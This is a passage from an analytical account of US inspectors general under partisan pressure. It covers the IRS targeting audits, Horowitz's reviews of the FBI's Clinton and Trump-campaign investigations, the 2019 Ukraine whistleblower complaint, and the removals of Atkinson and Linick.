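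The IRS was also at fault, because the auditors had asked for all documents on its handling of the increase in applications that might involve political advocacy, and it left out training materials from 2010 that used other names. On 9 July 2013, eight weeks after publication, it gave them two more documents from July 2010 that mentioned "Progressive". In one, the specialist who handled potential political cases had written that "'Progressive' applications are not considered 'Tea Parties'". Democrats could cite this as evidence that the IRS was watching for progressive groups too, and Republicans as evidence that it had treated them differently. George told Levin that his staff had not known about the documents and so had asked nobody about them.

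The audit does not state that progressive groups escaped scrutiny, but readers who learn that the IRS looked for Tea Party names will tend to assume it. An accurate answer to a narrow question can mislead in this way. Whoever frames the request decides which comparison is left out, but the auditors take responsibility for the result. Better auditing of the 298 cases would not have solved this, because the missing evidence lay outside them. George could have put the footnote about other names on the first page, or told the requester at the outset that an audit of unequal treatment needs a comparison group.

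### The complaint against George

In February 2014 two Democrats on the oversight committee, Gerald Connolly and Matt Cartwright, asked CIGIE's Integrity Committee, which receives allegations of misconduct against IGs, to investigate George. They argued that the audit and his dealings with the Republican majority fell short of the independence that IGs' professional standards require.

George stayed in office after the complaint, until his death in January 2024. The Integrity Committee can recommend action against an IG but cannot dismiss one. President Obama could have dismissed George, but George's audit had embarrassed his administration and the complaint came from members of his own party, so a dismissal would have looked like retaliation whatever the merits. The protection that IGs have against an angry president also makes it hard to act on a complaint that an IG has favoured the opposition.

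### The follow-up audit of 2017

George had told the July 2013 hearing that his office would audit other criteria the IRS had used. TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) came out on 28 September 2017, more than four years after the first audit. Much of the delay came from a Justice Department investigation, during which the auditors could not interview IRS officials. They began most interviews in November 2015, by which time many people had forgotten the details. Of the 21 former employees they approached, three agreed to talk.

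The auditors identified 259 criteria that the IRS might have used between 2004 and June 2013, and examined 17. Staff from both parties on several congressional committees suggested 11 of the 17, and the IRS suggested one. The other five came from training materials that the IRS had not handed over for the first audit.

The IRS had kept a list of the affected cases for only one of the 17 criteria. For the others, the auditors searched the case system for matching names and read the files. They found 146 political cases, but could confirm for only 83 that the IRS had selected them because of the criteria. The IRS had processed the other 63 while the criteria were in use. The table gives the nine criteria with the most cases. ACORN was a network that organised low-income communities, Emerge trains Democratic women to run for office, and Occupy was a left-wing protest movement.

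| Criterion | Cases | Under 1 year | 1–2 years | Over 2 years | Unnecessary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 61 | 53 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Healthcare Legislation | 16 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| ACORN Successors | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Medical Marijuana | 12 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| We the People | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| (name redacted) | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Border Patrol | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
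| Emerge | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Occupy | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The other eight | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

These figures partly support the Democrats' complaint, because some left-leaning applicants received the same treatment as the Tea Party groups. The IRS took more than a year over 18 of the 25 cases linked to ACORN, Emerge and Occupy, and it asked nine of those groups unnecessary questions. An auditor who had looked at these cases in 2012 would have written a different report. The scrutiny of ACORN's successors had begun with allegations from members of Congress, who can influence whom an agency investigates as well as what its IG audits.

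The IRS dealt with 53 of the 61 progressive cases within a year, while the first audit had found 129 potential political cases still open after more than a year. The second audit covered 146 cases over about nine years, and the first covered 298 over about two years. Ten cases appear in both.

The follow-up report also describes an internal IRS estimate from July 2012, based on the names of the groups on the agency's list of potential political cases. Of 199 social welfare organisations, about three-quarters appeared conservative and fewer than ten appeared liberal or progressive. Of 84 charities, slightly more than half appeared conservative and the rest had no obvious leaning. Conservative groups made up most of the list, which could reflect bias or could mean that most of the political groups applying in those years were conservative. Neither audit can settle this, because the auditors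 did not classify the applications that the IRS had let through.

After a two-year investigation, Democrats and Republicans on the Senate Finance Committee agreed in August 2015 that IRS management had failed, that most of the groups on the list were conservative, and that some left-leaning groups had also faced long delays. But according to Tax Notes' *Hatch, Wyden at Odds Over IRS Investigation Report Conclusions*, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat, concluded that the IRS had treated groups on both sides equally, while Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman, blamed political bias.

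The auditors studied the IRS's conduct, not their own office's dealings with Issa, so the 2017 audit cannot show whether George had favoured the Republicans in 2012. They also declined to judge whether the 17 criteria were appropriate, citing the missing records, though they repeated that selecting groups by name or policy position was wrong. A week after publication, TIGTA issued its *Agency Statement On Audit Report* (2017), which opened by restating the 2013 finding.

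However, the office had changed how it chose the scope. It consulted the staff of both parties, which made it harder to claim that one side had set the scope. But it did so to cover the criteria of "most congressional interest", so members of Congress and their staff still largely decided which of the 259 criteria the auditors examined.

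## The Justice Department reports on the FBI, 2018 and 2019

George's critics could argue that one party's complaint had set the scope of his audit. Horowitz, the Justice Department's IG, was less open to this criticism when he reviewed two FBI investigations from the 2016 presidential campaign, one involving each candidate. Chairs and ranking members of several congressional committees, private organisations and members of the public had all asked for the first review.

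Many Republicans thought that the FBI had gone easy on Hillary Clinton over her private email server and had then investigated Donald Trump's campaign without good cause. Many Democrats thought that James Comey, the FBI director, had cost Clinton votes by returning to her case days before the election. Horowitz reported on the Clinton investigation in June 2018 and on the Trump investigation in December 2019, and each party found something in both reports that it could use.

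### The Clinton email investigation

Clinton had used a private server for her email as secretary of state, and in July 2015 the FBI began investigating whether she had mishandled classified information. On 5 July 2016 Comey announced that the FBI was recommending no charges. On 28 October, 11 days before the election, he wrote to Congress that the FBI had learned of more emails that seemed relevant.

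Horowitz's staff spent 17 months on their review. Horowitz (2018) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* that they went through more than 1.2 million documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. They could not re-examine every decision in a year-long investigation, so they chose the controversial ones, including immunity agreements for three witnesses and the decision to let two of Clinton's lawyers attend her interview although the lawyers were witnesses.

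The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of Various Actions by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2018) looked for evidence that officials had acted for reasons other than the merits of the case. If officials had picked one of several reasonable options, Horowitz did not call the choice improper, even if he thought another would have worked better. He found no "documentary or testimonial evidence" that political bias had directly affected any of the decisions he tested this way.

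Employees' text messages made that conclusion hard to defend. Five people who worked on the Clinton case had used FBI devices to send messages that supported Clinton or attacked Trump. They included Peter Strzok, a senior counterintelligence official who worked on both investigations, and Lisa Page, a lawyer for the deputy director. In August 2016 Lisa Page asked Strzok for reassurance that Trump would never become president, and he replied, "We'll stop it." Horowitz wrote that this implied a willingness to use official powers to affect the election. But Strzok had not been the sole decision-maker for any of the decisions Horowitz examined, and he and Lisa Page had sometimes argued for tougher measures in the Clinton case, such as search warrants.

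Horowitz reached a different conclusion about a laptop belonging to Anthony Weiner, a former congressman whose wife was a close aide to Clinton. FBI agents in New York found Clinton's emails on it in September 2016. By 29 September the FBI's leaders knew nearly everything they later cited to justify a search warrant, but they did not act until late October, after prosecutors in New York had complained. They said this was partly because key staff had moved to the Russia investigation. Horowitz "did not have confidence" that Strzok's decision to put that investigation first was free from bias. He found no evidence that anyone else had shelved the laptop to protect Clinton. The delay did not help her, because it pushed Comey's letter into the last days of the campaign.

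Horowitz was harshest about Comey, who had hidden his plan for the July announcement from the attorney general until that morning so that she could not stop it. Horowitz called this "extraordinary and insubordinate", and he called the October letter a serious error of judgment. He found no evidence that political preferences influenced either decision. But he was not persuaded by Comey's reasons for speaking publicly about Clinton's case while following the department's rule of silence on the Russia investigation.

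The finding on bias was based only on the records available to the staff. Horowitz listed some of the gaps in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Questions for the Record from Senator Charles E. Grassley* (2018), his written answers to the senator. The department kept text messages for only five to seven days, so his staff had none from the prosecutors, who said they had not used texts on the case beyond receiving a few about logistics. Strzok refused access to his personal email account, and Horowitz did not think he had enough evidence for a search warrant. Horowitz also told the Senate committee that his finding should not be extended to other decisions by the employees who had sent the messages.

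### The Trump campaign investigation

On 31 July 2016 the FBI opened an investigation, code-named Crossfire Hurricane, into whether people in Trump's campaign were coordinating with the Russian government. A friendly foreign government had just reported a conversation in which George Papadopoulos, a campaign adviser, suggested that Russia had offered to help the campaign by anonymously releasing information damaging to Clinton.

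Horowitz's staff conducted more than 170 interviews for the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019). He concluded that the FBI had enough grounds to open the case. The FBI's rules allow a full investigation when specific facts reasonably indicate a possible crime or threat to national security, and Horowitz thought the tip met this "low threshold". Bill Priestap, the head of counterintelligence, decided to open the case after several days of discussion with other senior officials, including Strzok, who worked for him. Horowitz found no evidence in documents or testimony that bias had influenced Priestap. He was concerned, though, that no rule required the FBI to consult the department before investigating a presidential campaign.

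He was much more critical of what the FBI did next. In October 2016 it asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to consider requests to monitor suspected foreign agents, for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser who is not related to Lisa Page. Government lawyers had thought the evidence too thin in August, but the FBI tried again after receiving reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. A research firm whose client had links to the Democratic Party had hired Steele to look into Trump's ties to Russia. The court approved the request, and three renewals extended the surveillance to about 11 months.

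FBI policy requires every factual statement in such an application to be "scrupulously accurate". Horowitz identified at least 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. They included the following:

- The FBI did not tell the court that Carter Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013, or that he had told that agency about some of the Russian contacts that the FBI was now citing against him.
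- The first application described Steele's earlier reporting as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". Only some of it had been corroborated, and prosecutors had never used it in court.
- Carter Page had told an FBI informant that he had never met Paul Manafort, the campaign manager for whom he was supposedly acting as a go-between with Russia. The FBI left this out.
- In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that contradicted parts of Steele's reports. The later renewals mentioned the interview and described the source as truthful, but left out the contradictions.
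- An FBI lawyer altered an email from the other agency to make it appear that Carter Page was "not a source" for it. An agent relied on the altered email when he signed the last renewal.

Together, the mistakes made the evidence against Carter Page look stronger than it was. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had misled anyone on purpose, but they gave him no satisfactory explanation for the mistakes. He declined to speculate whether the court would have refused the applications if it had known everything.

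### Half a report for each party

On the day the first report came out, Trey Gowdy, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee, said he was "alarmed, angered, and deeply disappointed" by the FBI's failures in investigating Clinton (House Oversight Committee, *Chairman Gowdy Statement on Inspector General Report*, 2018). Charles Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Horowitz in writing whether the month of inaction over the laptop could fairly be attributed to political bias, given what he called overwhelming circumstantial evidence. Horowitz referred him to a chapter of the report. The senior Democrats on two House committees, Jerrold Nadler and Elijah Cummings, concentrated on Comey's departures from the rules and concluded that the FBI had helped Trump win.

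The parties divided up the second report in much the same way. The Office of Rep. Clay Higgins (2019), a Louisiana Republican, announced it by quoting at length from the attorney general's criticism of the FBI. At a Senate hearing two days later, Dianne Feinstein, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Horowitz whether he had heard anything to change his findings. According to Law & Crime, he replied, "No, we stand by our findings."

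Democrats later found Horowitz's criticism of the FBI useful because it suggested that there was nothing left to discover. In House Judiciary Committee Democrats' 2023 *Nadler Opening Statement for Hearing on Durham Report*, Nadler dismissed Durham's rival investigation on the grounds that it had uncovered no wrongdoing that Horowitz had not already found in 2019.

Most of these quotations were accurate. The FBI can have good reason to open an investigation and then mislead a court during it, so a politician who quotes only one finding has not misquoted Horowitz. Politicians go wrong when they use one finding to settle the other question, for example by citing the 17 errors as proof that the FBI had no reason to investigate.

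### The attorney general disputes a finding

William Barr, the attorney general and so Horowitz's agency head, responded on 9 December 2019, the day the report came out. In the Department of Justice's *Statement by Attorney General William P. Barr*, he praised Horowitz's work as a credit to the department. But he also said that the report "now makes clear" that the FBI had investigated a campaign "on the thinnest of suspicions", which in his view did not justify the steps it took. Horowitz had concluded that the grounds were sufficient. Barr was entitled to disagree, but he presented his own view as something the report showed. PolitiFact rated his claim "Mostly False".

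John Durham, a federal prosecutor whom Barr had appointed to investigate the origins of the Russia case, also issued a statement that day. He said he had told Horowitz a month earlier that he disagreed with some conclusions "as to predication and how the FBI case was opened" (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut, *Statement of U.S. Attorney John H. Durham*). Predication means the factual grounds for an investigation. Durham did not say which conclusions he meant (CT Mirror, 2019). He added that his own inquiry, unlike Horowitz's, was not limited to information from within the Justice Department.

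Horowitz told the Senate that the public statement had surprised him, according to The Washington Times (2019). He also said Durham had told him at the earlier meeting that the tip was enough for a preliminary investigation, Law & Crime reported. That account narrowed the disagreement, at least in part, to whether the FBI should have opened a full investigation. Horowitz had already found in his report that the FBI could have taken every step up to the first surveillance order in either type of investigation, though a preliminary one would not have allowed the surveillance itself.

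Durham published his final report in May 2023. According to Michigan Public (2023), he criticised the FBI for opening a full investigation on "raw, unanalyzed and uncorroborated intelligence" and for handling matters concerning Clinton's campaign differently. Horowitz compared the opening with the FBI's rules, while Durham also compared it with the FBI's conduct in other cases. An agency can follow a permissive rule and still apply it more readily to one side, so Horowitz's finding does not rule out unequal treatment.

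Barr did not stop Horowitz from publishing the report or change its text, but on the day it came out he publicly rejected its main conclusion, which favoured the FBI. The report also criticised the bureau, but Christopher Wray, the FBI director under Barr, accepted its findings in a reply to Horowitz that Lawfare printed alongside the other statements.

### How Horowitz tried to stay credible

Horowitz published enough evidence for readers to disagree with him. The 2018 report runs to more than 500 pages and quotes the messages most damaging to his finding on bias. He told senators he had set out the facts so that Congress and the public could make their own assessment. The 2019 report now opens with a list of corrections. One correction changed a claim that Steele's source "had no discussion" of WikiLeaks to say that the source did not recall any. The original wording had overstated the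 evidence against the FBI.

Horowitz also kept his conclusions narrow and repeated them in the same terms to everyone. He testified to committees of both chambers, where members of both parties could question him, and when Grassley pressed him to go further he mostly quoted the report. This consistency makes it harder to accuse an IG of telling each side what it wants to hear. But few people outside the OIG will distinguish "we found no evidence that bias affected these decisions" from "there was no bias", and Horowitz's refusal to elaborate left politicians to explain the difference.

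Horowitz also followed the lines of authority when he shared information. In July 2017, almost a year before publication, he told the deputy attorney general and Robert Mueller, the special counsel who had taken over the Russia investigation, about Strzok's messages. Mueller's office removed Strzok the next day or soon after. When Horowitz's staff discovered the altered email, he promptly informed the attorney general and the FBI director. When Grassley asked for the names of FBI employees whom the 2018 report had left anonymous, Horowitz referred him to the FBI. This let him disclose misconduct to Congress while leaving the agency to make decisions about its own staff.

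### Whether criticism from both sides proves fairness

Anger from both parties doesn't show that a report is fair, though people who defend an IG in this position often argue that it does. A fair report on a bitterly disputed subject will probably anger both parties, but a careless one may too, because it gives everyone something to complain about.

Criticism from both parties is evidence that a report is fair only to the extent that fair reports attract it more often than poor ones do. Suppose 80 percent of fair reports on a subject like this draw complaints from both parties, and 60 percent of poor reports do too. A reader who first thought a report equally likely to be fair or poor should, after hearing both parties complain, put the chance that it is fair at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument is weak unless poor reports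 rarely anger both sides.

The argument could also encourage an IG to look for one criticism of each party and stop there, even if the truth is much closer to one party's account. A complaint from only one party does not show that a report is wrong either, as the IRS's concession of George's main finding illustrates.

Grassley's and Nadler's criticisms both relied on facts that Horowitz had established, and Barr and Durham mainly disputed his judgment that the FBI had met the threshold for opening its investigation. Durham had four years and could gather evidence outside the department, which Horowitz could not, so he was well placed to find any serious errors in Horowitz's factual account. He reached harsher conclusions about the FBI, but he also relied on Horowitz's work. His only conviction, of the lawyer who altered the email, came from a case that Horowitz's office had developed.

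### What followed

The FBI told reporters in 2023 that it had long since carried out dozens of corrective actions, and that these would have prevented the missteps Durham described had they been in place in 2016, according to Axios' *Special counsel Durham blasts FBI's Trump-Russia investigation* (2023). Barr disagreed with Horowitz about the opening of the investigation but accepted his findings on surveillance. In the Department of Justice's *Statement from Attorney General William P. Barr on House Legislation*, he supported a bill partly because it addressed compliance failures that the IG had identified. The House and Senate passed different versions of the bill, and it never became law.

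Horowitz's auditors then checked whether the Carter Page case was unusual. In March 2020 they reported on a sample of 29 other surveillance applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and the auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25. The Justice Department also reviewed the 29 applications itself. The *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers* announced that the department had found only two material errors and had concluded that neither invalidated the court's permission.

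The FBI was careless in ordinary cases too, which makes it more plausible that carelessness, not bias, caused its mistakes about Carter Page. But the 17 errors in his case were significant, and if the department's count is right, errors that serious were rare elsewhere, which would be some evidence of bias.

Horowitz also asked Congress for more power. In his later *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* to the Senate homeland security committee, he explained that he could not compel former officials or outsiders to testify. This had affected the 2019 review's examination of Steele's reports, because the head of the firm that hired Steele had refused an interview. Horowitz also needed the deputy attorney general's permission to investigate professional misconduct by the department's lawyers, and the deputy had refused every request.

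In February 2018, before either report came out, Trump accused Horowitz of partisanship in a tweet, according to Connecticut Public's *The Government's Busy Watchdogs*. Horowitz, an Obama appointee who had served under presidents of both parties, replied that his job was to follow the facts regardless of politics. When Trump fired a group of IGs in January 2025, he kept Horowitz. The 2019 report had given Trump strong evidence of FBI misconduct, which may have helped, but nobody outside the White House can tell. In June 2025, Horowitz left the Justice Department to become IG of the Federal Reserve Board and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where the Board's chair, not the president, appoints the IG.

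## The 2019 intelligence whistleblower complaint and the removals that followed

Barr publicly disputed Horowitz's 2019 report but did not keep it from Congress. A few months earlier, Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, had refused to pass on material that his IG, Michael Atkinson, believed Congress had to see. President Trump had appointed Atkinson in 2018 to oversee the intelligence community, the 18 agencies and offices that the director coordinates.

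### Six weeks in August and September

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee sent Atkinson's office a complaint about a 25 July phone call between Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. The complainant had not heard the call, but wrote that White House officials had described Trump pressing Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a possible opponent in the 2020 election, and Biden's son Hunter. The complainant wanted to tell the congressional intelligence committees.

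Intelligence employees cannot freely take secrets to Congress, but the law lets them report an "urgent concern" through a process that starts with the IG. Atkinson had 14 days to assess the complaint and used all of them. On 26 August he sent it to Maguire after finding that it appeared credible and was an urgent concern. He also told Maguire that the complainant showed signs of "an arguable political bias" in favour of one of Trump's rivals, but that this had not changed his view that the allegations appeared credible.

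Maguire had seven days to forward the complaint to the committees. Schiff (2019), the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, calculated that it should have arrived by 2 September. Maguire's lawyers had instead asked the Justice Department whether he had to send it. On 3 September the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered that he did not.

Six days later the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) wrote to Schiff and to Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican. Atkinson told them that a complaint existed, that he had found it credible and urgent, and that Maguire had not sent it, but he did not tell them what it was about. He believed Maguire was acting in good faith but had departed from past practice, since earlier directors had sent complaints to the committees even when the IG had decided they were not urgent concerns.

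Schiff demanded the complaint on 10 September and issued a subpoena three days later. On 17 September the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) wrote again to report an "impasse". Atkinson had asked Maguire for permission to tell the committees at least the complaint's general subject, but had not received it. He disagreed with the decision to withhold the complaint but accepted that it bound him.

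By the time Schiff released the two letters on 19 September, the Washington Post had already reported that the complaint concerned a "promise" Trump had made to a foreign leader (PBS, 2019). Within a week the White House published its record of the call, in which Trump asked Zelensky to look into the Bidens. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him on 5 February 2020.

### What the statute required

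The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* sets out the statute that governs Atkinson's old post, which Congress created in 2010. In 2019 the route for an urgent concern worked as follows:

- An employee who intended to report an urgent concern to Congress could take it to the IG.
- The IG had 14 days to determine whether the complaint "appears credible". If it did, he had to send the director both the complaint and notice of his finding.
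- The director had to forward both to the intelligence committees within seven days, with any comments he wished to add.
- If the IG did not find the complaint credible, or did not pass it on accurately, the employee could go to the committees directly. The employee first had to notify the director, through the IG, and then follow the director's instructions on how to make contact securely.

Congress had given employees a way around an IG who blocked a complaint, but not around a director who did. Atkinson had found the complaint credible and sent it to Maguire, so on a plain reading of the statute the employee had no right to go to the committees directly. Even with that right, the employee would have needed instructions from Maguire, who did not intend to give any. A court could not step in either, because the statute bars judicial review of what the director or the IG does under this procedure.

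Atkinson still had one way to reach Congress on his own authority. If an IG cannot resolve a difference with the director that affects the IG's duties, the statute requires the IG to notify the intelligence committees immediately. Atkinson relied on this rule for his letter of 17 September and named two duties that the dispute affected: his responsibility to a complainant who wanted to reach Congress lawfully, and his duty to keep the committees informed of significant problems. The rule allowed him to report the disagreement but did not clearly allow him to hand over the classified complaint itself.

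Unlike most agency heads, the director of national intelligence can also stop an IG's investigation to protect vital national security interests, but he must then send the committees his reasons within seven days. Maguire did not use this power. By deciding that the complaint fell outside the urgent-concern procedure, he avoided any deadline for explaining himself to Congress.

### The case for withholding the complaint

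The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) rests on the statute's definition of an urgent concern, which required a serious problem or violation of law to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority. Steven Engel, who headed the office, wrote that the president is not a member of the intelligence community and that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity. The complaint had reached the IG only because the person who heard about the call worked in intelligence.

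Engel supported this reading by pointing to the limits on an IG's job. Federal appeals courts had ruled in 1993 and 2001 that an IG may check how an agency carries out its mission but may not carry out the mission himself. Atkinson could therefore review how the director handled foreign interference in elections, but he could not investigate the interference. Engel thought it would be odd if employees could use the urgent-concern procedure to report matters the IG had no power to investigate.

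Jason Klitenic, Maguire's general counsel, added the constitutional argument in a letter to the committees (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2019). He quoted two Democratic administrations. When Bill Clinton signed the 1998 law that created the procedure, he declared that it did not limit his authority to control the disclosure of certain classified information. The Obama administration told the Senate in 2010 that a law giving intelligence employees "unilateral discretion" to disclose secrets to Congress would be unconstitutional. Klitenic also wrote that the complaint described confidential and possibly privileged communications by people outside the intelligence community, and that Maguire had no authority to release them on his own.

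This was the executive branch's 1977 claim, applied to a particular document. The claim has merit because a president needs to speak frankly to foreign leaders, which would be harder if any employee could send Congress an account of the call. But Maguire was protecting the confidentiality of the president whom the complaint accused. As an alternative, Engel had referred the allegation to the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The complainant had written that Trump wanted Ukrainian investigators to meet Barr, who ran that department.

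Engel's opinion did not rely on the constitutional argument because he thought the statute's wording settled the question. He had a strong case on the meaning of "intelligence activity". Atkinson had answered that the director leads the effort to protect elections from foreign interference, and that a senior official who sought foreign help could be exposed to "serious national security and counterintelligence risks". Both points may be true even of matters unrelated to how an intelligence agency operates.

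### The inspectors general object

Engel's weaker point was about who had the authority to decide. On 22 October the IGs' joint council, CIGIE, asked him in a letter to withdraw or modify the opinion, complaining that he had "effectively overruled" Atkinson's determination. According to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019), Horowitz, the council's chair, and his deputy, Allison Lerner of the National Science Foundation, sent the letter, and 65 permanent and acting IGs co-signed it.

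In a letter quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Inspectors General Bash DOJ Handling Of Ukraine Whistleblower’s Complaint*, the IGs argued that the law does not let an agency head "or any other party for that matter" second-guess an IG's good-faith finding. A director who can decide that a complaint is not an urgent concern can stop any complaint, including one about himself. The IG Act has a parallel procedure for other agencies that do intelligence work, so the opinion would affect their IGs too. The IGs also expected a "chilling effect" on employees throughout the government, who might not report wrongdoing if they thought their reports would have no effect or expose them to reprisals.

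They also considered the complaint urgent because it alleged that White House lawyers hid the record of the call in a computer system reserved for highly classified intelligence. Euronews (2019) quoted the IGs' view that this alleged misuse of the system related to the director's operations.

The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) replied on 25 October. Engel noted that Atkinson had not discussed the computer system when he found the complaint credible, and that Maguire had since testified that the matter was outside his authority. He pointed out that the statute lets the IG determine whether a complaint "appears credible", but gives neither the IG nor the director the final decision on whether it meets the definition. He argued that every official with a duty under a law must check that the law applies. He also wrote that his opinion had not interpreted the laws against reprisals and that several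 of them would still protect the complainant.

Engel was right that the 2019 text left the question open. Two officials disagreed about it, so one answer had to prevail. That answer came from an office that advises the executive branch, and Atkinson treated it as binding.

Engel also argued that the system had worked. He said Atkinson, with Maguire's support, had told the committees about the disagreement, which began a process that "led directly" to the president's decision to release the complaint. Atkinson's first letter was essential, since without it the committees might not have known what to ask for. But on 17 September, eight days after that letter, Atkinson still could not tell them the complaint's subject. They learned it while newspapers were publishing details and Schiff was pressing his subpoena, so it is hard to credit the release to the statutory procedure alone.

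### How Congress changed the procedure

Congress settled the question in March 2022 by giving the IG "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. That December, it widened the definition to include intelligence activities outside the director's authority, as long as they are activities of the federal government and matters of national security.

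A complaint like the one in 2019 would probably still raise a dispute over whether a president's call is an intelligence activity, but the IG would decide that question. The amendments do not remove the constitutional claim that Klitenic made, so a director could still rely on it to refuse to forward a complaint. The IG could again tell the committees about the disagreement.

The start of the IG's 14 days has also changed. The period once ran from the date the IG received the complaint, but under the current text in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, it runs from the date the employee confirms an intention to report to Congress. Congress made the matching change to the other intelligence IGs' procedure in December 2024, according to the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*.

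### Why Trump removed Atkinson

Republicans had attacked Atkinson's handling of the complaint as soon as it became public. On 30 September 2019, McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019), three leading House Republicans, wrote to him that the allegations were based on press reports, speculation and similar material. On the same day, three Republican senators asked about the complaint form. Critics suspected that Atkinson's office had relaxed a requirement for first-hand knowledge to accept this complaint. He answered in a press statement. Johnson, Grassley and Lee (2019) found the statement incomplete in their *Letter to the Hon. Michael Atkinson, Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*.

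The statute required only that a complaint appear credible, not that the complainant have first-hand knowledge. That standard is low because the IG has two weeks to apply it. The White House record of the call then confirmed the central allegation. The critics had better reason to ask about the complainant's possible bias, but Atkinson had already raised that in his letter to Maguire.

On 3 April 2020, two months after the acquittal, Trump wrote to the intelligence committees that he was removing Atkinson. He said he needed "the fullest confidence" in his IGs and no longer had it in Atkinson. Reagan had used the same phrase in 1981. Trump was more specific with reporters the next day, accusing Atkinson of doing a "terrible job" and of taking a "fake report" to Congress. Atkinson had in fact sent the report to Maguire, as the law required, and had told the committees only that it existed.

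Atkinson said publicly that it was hard not to think he had lost the president's confidence by faithfully carrying out his legal duties. Horowitz defended him on behalf of CIGIE, citing Maguire's testimony that Atkinson had done everything "by the book". Maguire, the agency head, had therefore accepted his IG's conduct even while refusing to do what the IG wanted, but the president, whom the complaint accused, had not accepted it. Grassley, despite his earlier questions about the form, joined senators of both parties in asking Trump for a fuller explanation.

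The law required 30 days' notice to Congress, but Trump put Atkinson on leave immediately, so Congress had no chance to argue for him while he was still working. The December 2022 law requires a president to give the committees "detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing the intelligence community's IG, and generally bars the president from putting the IG on leave during the notice period.

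### Linick and the secretary of state

Steve Linick had been the State Department's IG since 2013, and the first complaints about him came from Democrats. Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign accused people in his office of bias against her. In May 2016 he reported that she had broken the department's record-keeping rules with her private email, and that his staff had found no sign that she had asked for approval. Her opponents could then quote an official finding against her.

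Trump removed Linick on 15 May 2020, again writing that he no longer had the fullest confidence in the inspector general. This time the recommendation came from the agency head, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, who confirmed it and said he should have made it earlier. Pompeo complained that Linick was undermining the department's mission and not doing work that was "additive" for it. The department also blamed Linick's office for the leak of a draft report in 2019, although a review by the Defense Department's inspector general had found no evidence that the office was responsible.

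House Democrats instead pointed to Linick's investigations of Pompeo. Linick had been looking into whether Pompeo used department staff for personal errands, and into the emergency Pompeo declared in 2019 to sell arms to Saudi Arabia and other countries without the usual review by Congress. Pompeo denied retaliating and said he had not known about the errands inquiry. He did know about the arms sales inquiry, because he had answered written questions for it.

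The two inquiries continued after Linick's removal. In August 2020 his office reported that the emergency declaration had complied with the law but that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians. In April 2021 it reported that Pompeo and his wife had broken ethics rules by making more than 100 requests to staff. Neither report shows why Pompeo wanted Linick removed, though the second makes the Democrats' suspicion more reasonable.

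Atkinson lost his post after he told Congress about a dispute with his agency head, but Linick could be dismissed without one. Pompeo wanted an IG who helped the department carry out its policies, much as an official in the 2014 interviews had wanted the IG to validate the agency's good performance. A secretary with that view can regard ordinary audits as disloyal, and the president may hear only the secretary's opinion of the IG.

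### Complaints that stalled in 2025 and 2026

Complainants have since had trouble with IGs' offices as well as with agency heads. On 1 August 2025 Whistleblower Aid, which gives whistleblowers legal help, sent its *Request for investigation into Department of Justice Office of Inspector General mishandling* (2025) to the leaders of two congressional committees and to CIGIE's Integrity Committee. It asked them to investigate how the Justice Department IG's office had treated a client's protected disclosure. The request is one side's account, but it illustrates that dual reporting also lets a complainant ask Congress to look into an IG when the IG is the problem.

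The 2019 problem of getting a complaint to Congress returned in a different form when an intelligence employee filed a complaint in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. Congressional leaders did not see it until February 2026. The employee's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of delaying it by not providing instructions for sending it securely, and her office denied any wrongdoing. The acting IG had found the allegation against Gabbard not credible, which should have allowed the employee to take the complaint directly to the committees. But doing so still requires the director's instructions, even when the complaint is about the director, and the 2022 amendments did not change this.

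Christopher Fox, who became the intelligence community's IG in October 2025, described resistance from the agencies in his *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026) for a closed House hearing on 24 June 2026. He reported that his office had received 52 urgent-concern complaints over the past five fiscal years, and that a review at the start of his tenure had found "systemic delays and coordination problems" in how the office handled them. Employees have evidently kept using the procedure since the IGs warned of a chilling effect, but the number of complaints doesn't show how many people decided not to file.

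Fox accused agencies of "delay, deter, deny" tactics and gave a recent example. In October 2025 a private citizen told part of the director's office about alleged crimes by someone who worked for another intelligence agency. Staff in the director's office drafted a classified memorandum and shared it with that agency's leaders. The unsigned draft spread to at least three other government bodies and then to the press. The other agency's security office opened an investigation into only the director's staff, though its officials later admitted they had no authority to investigate them.

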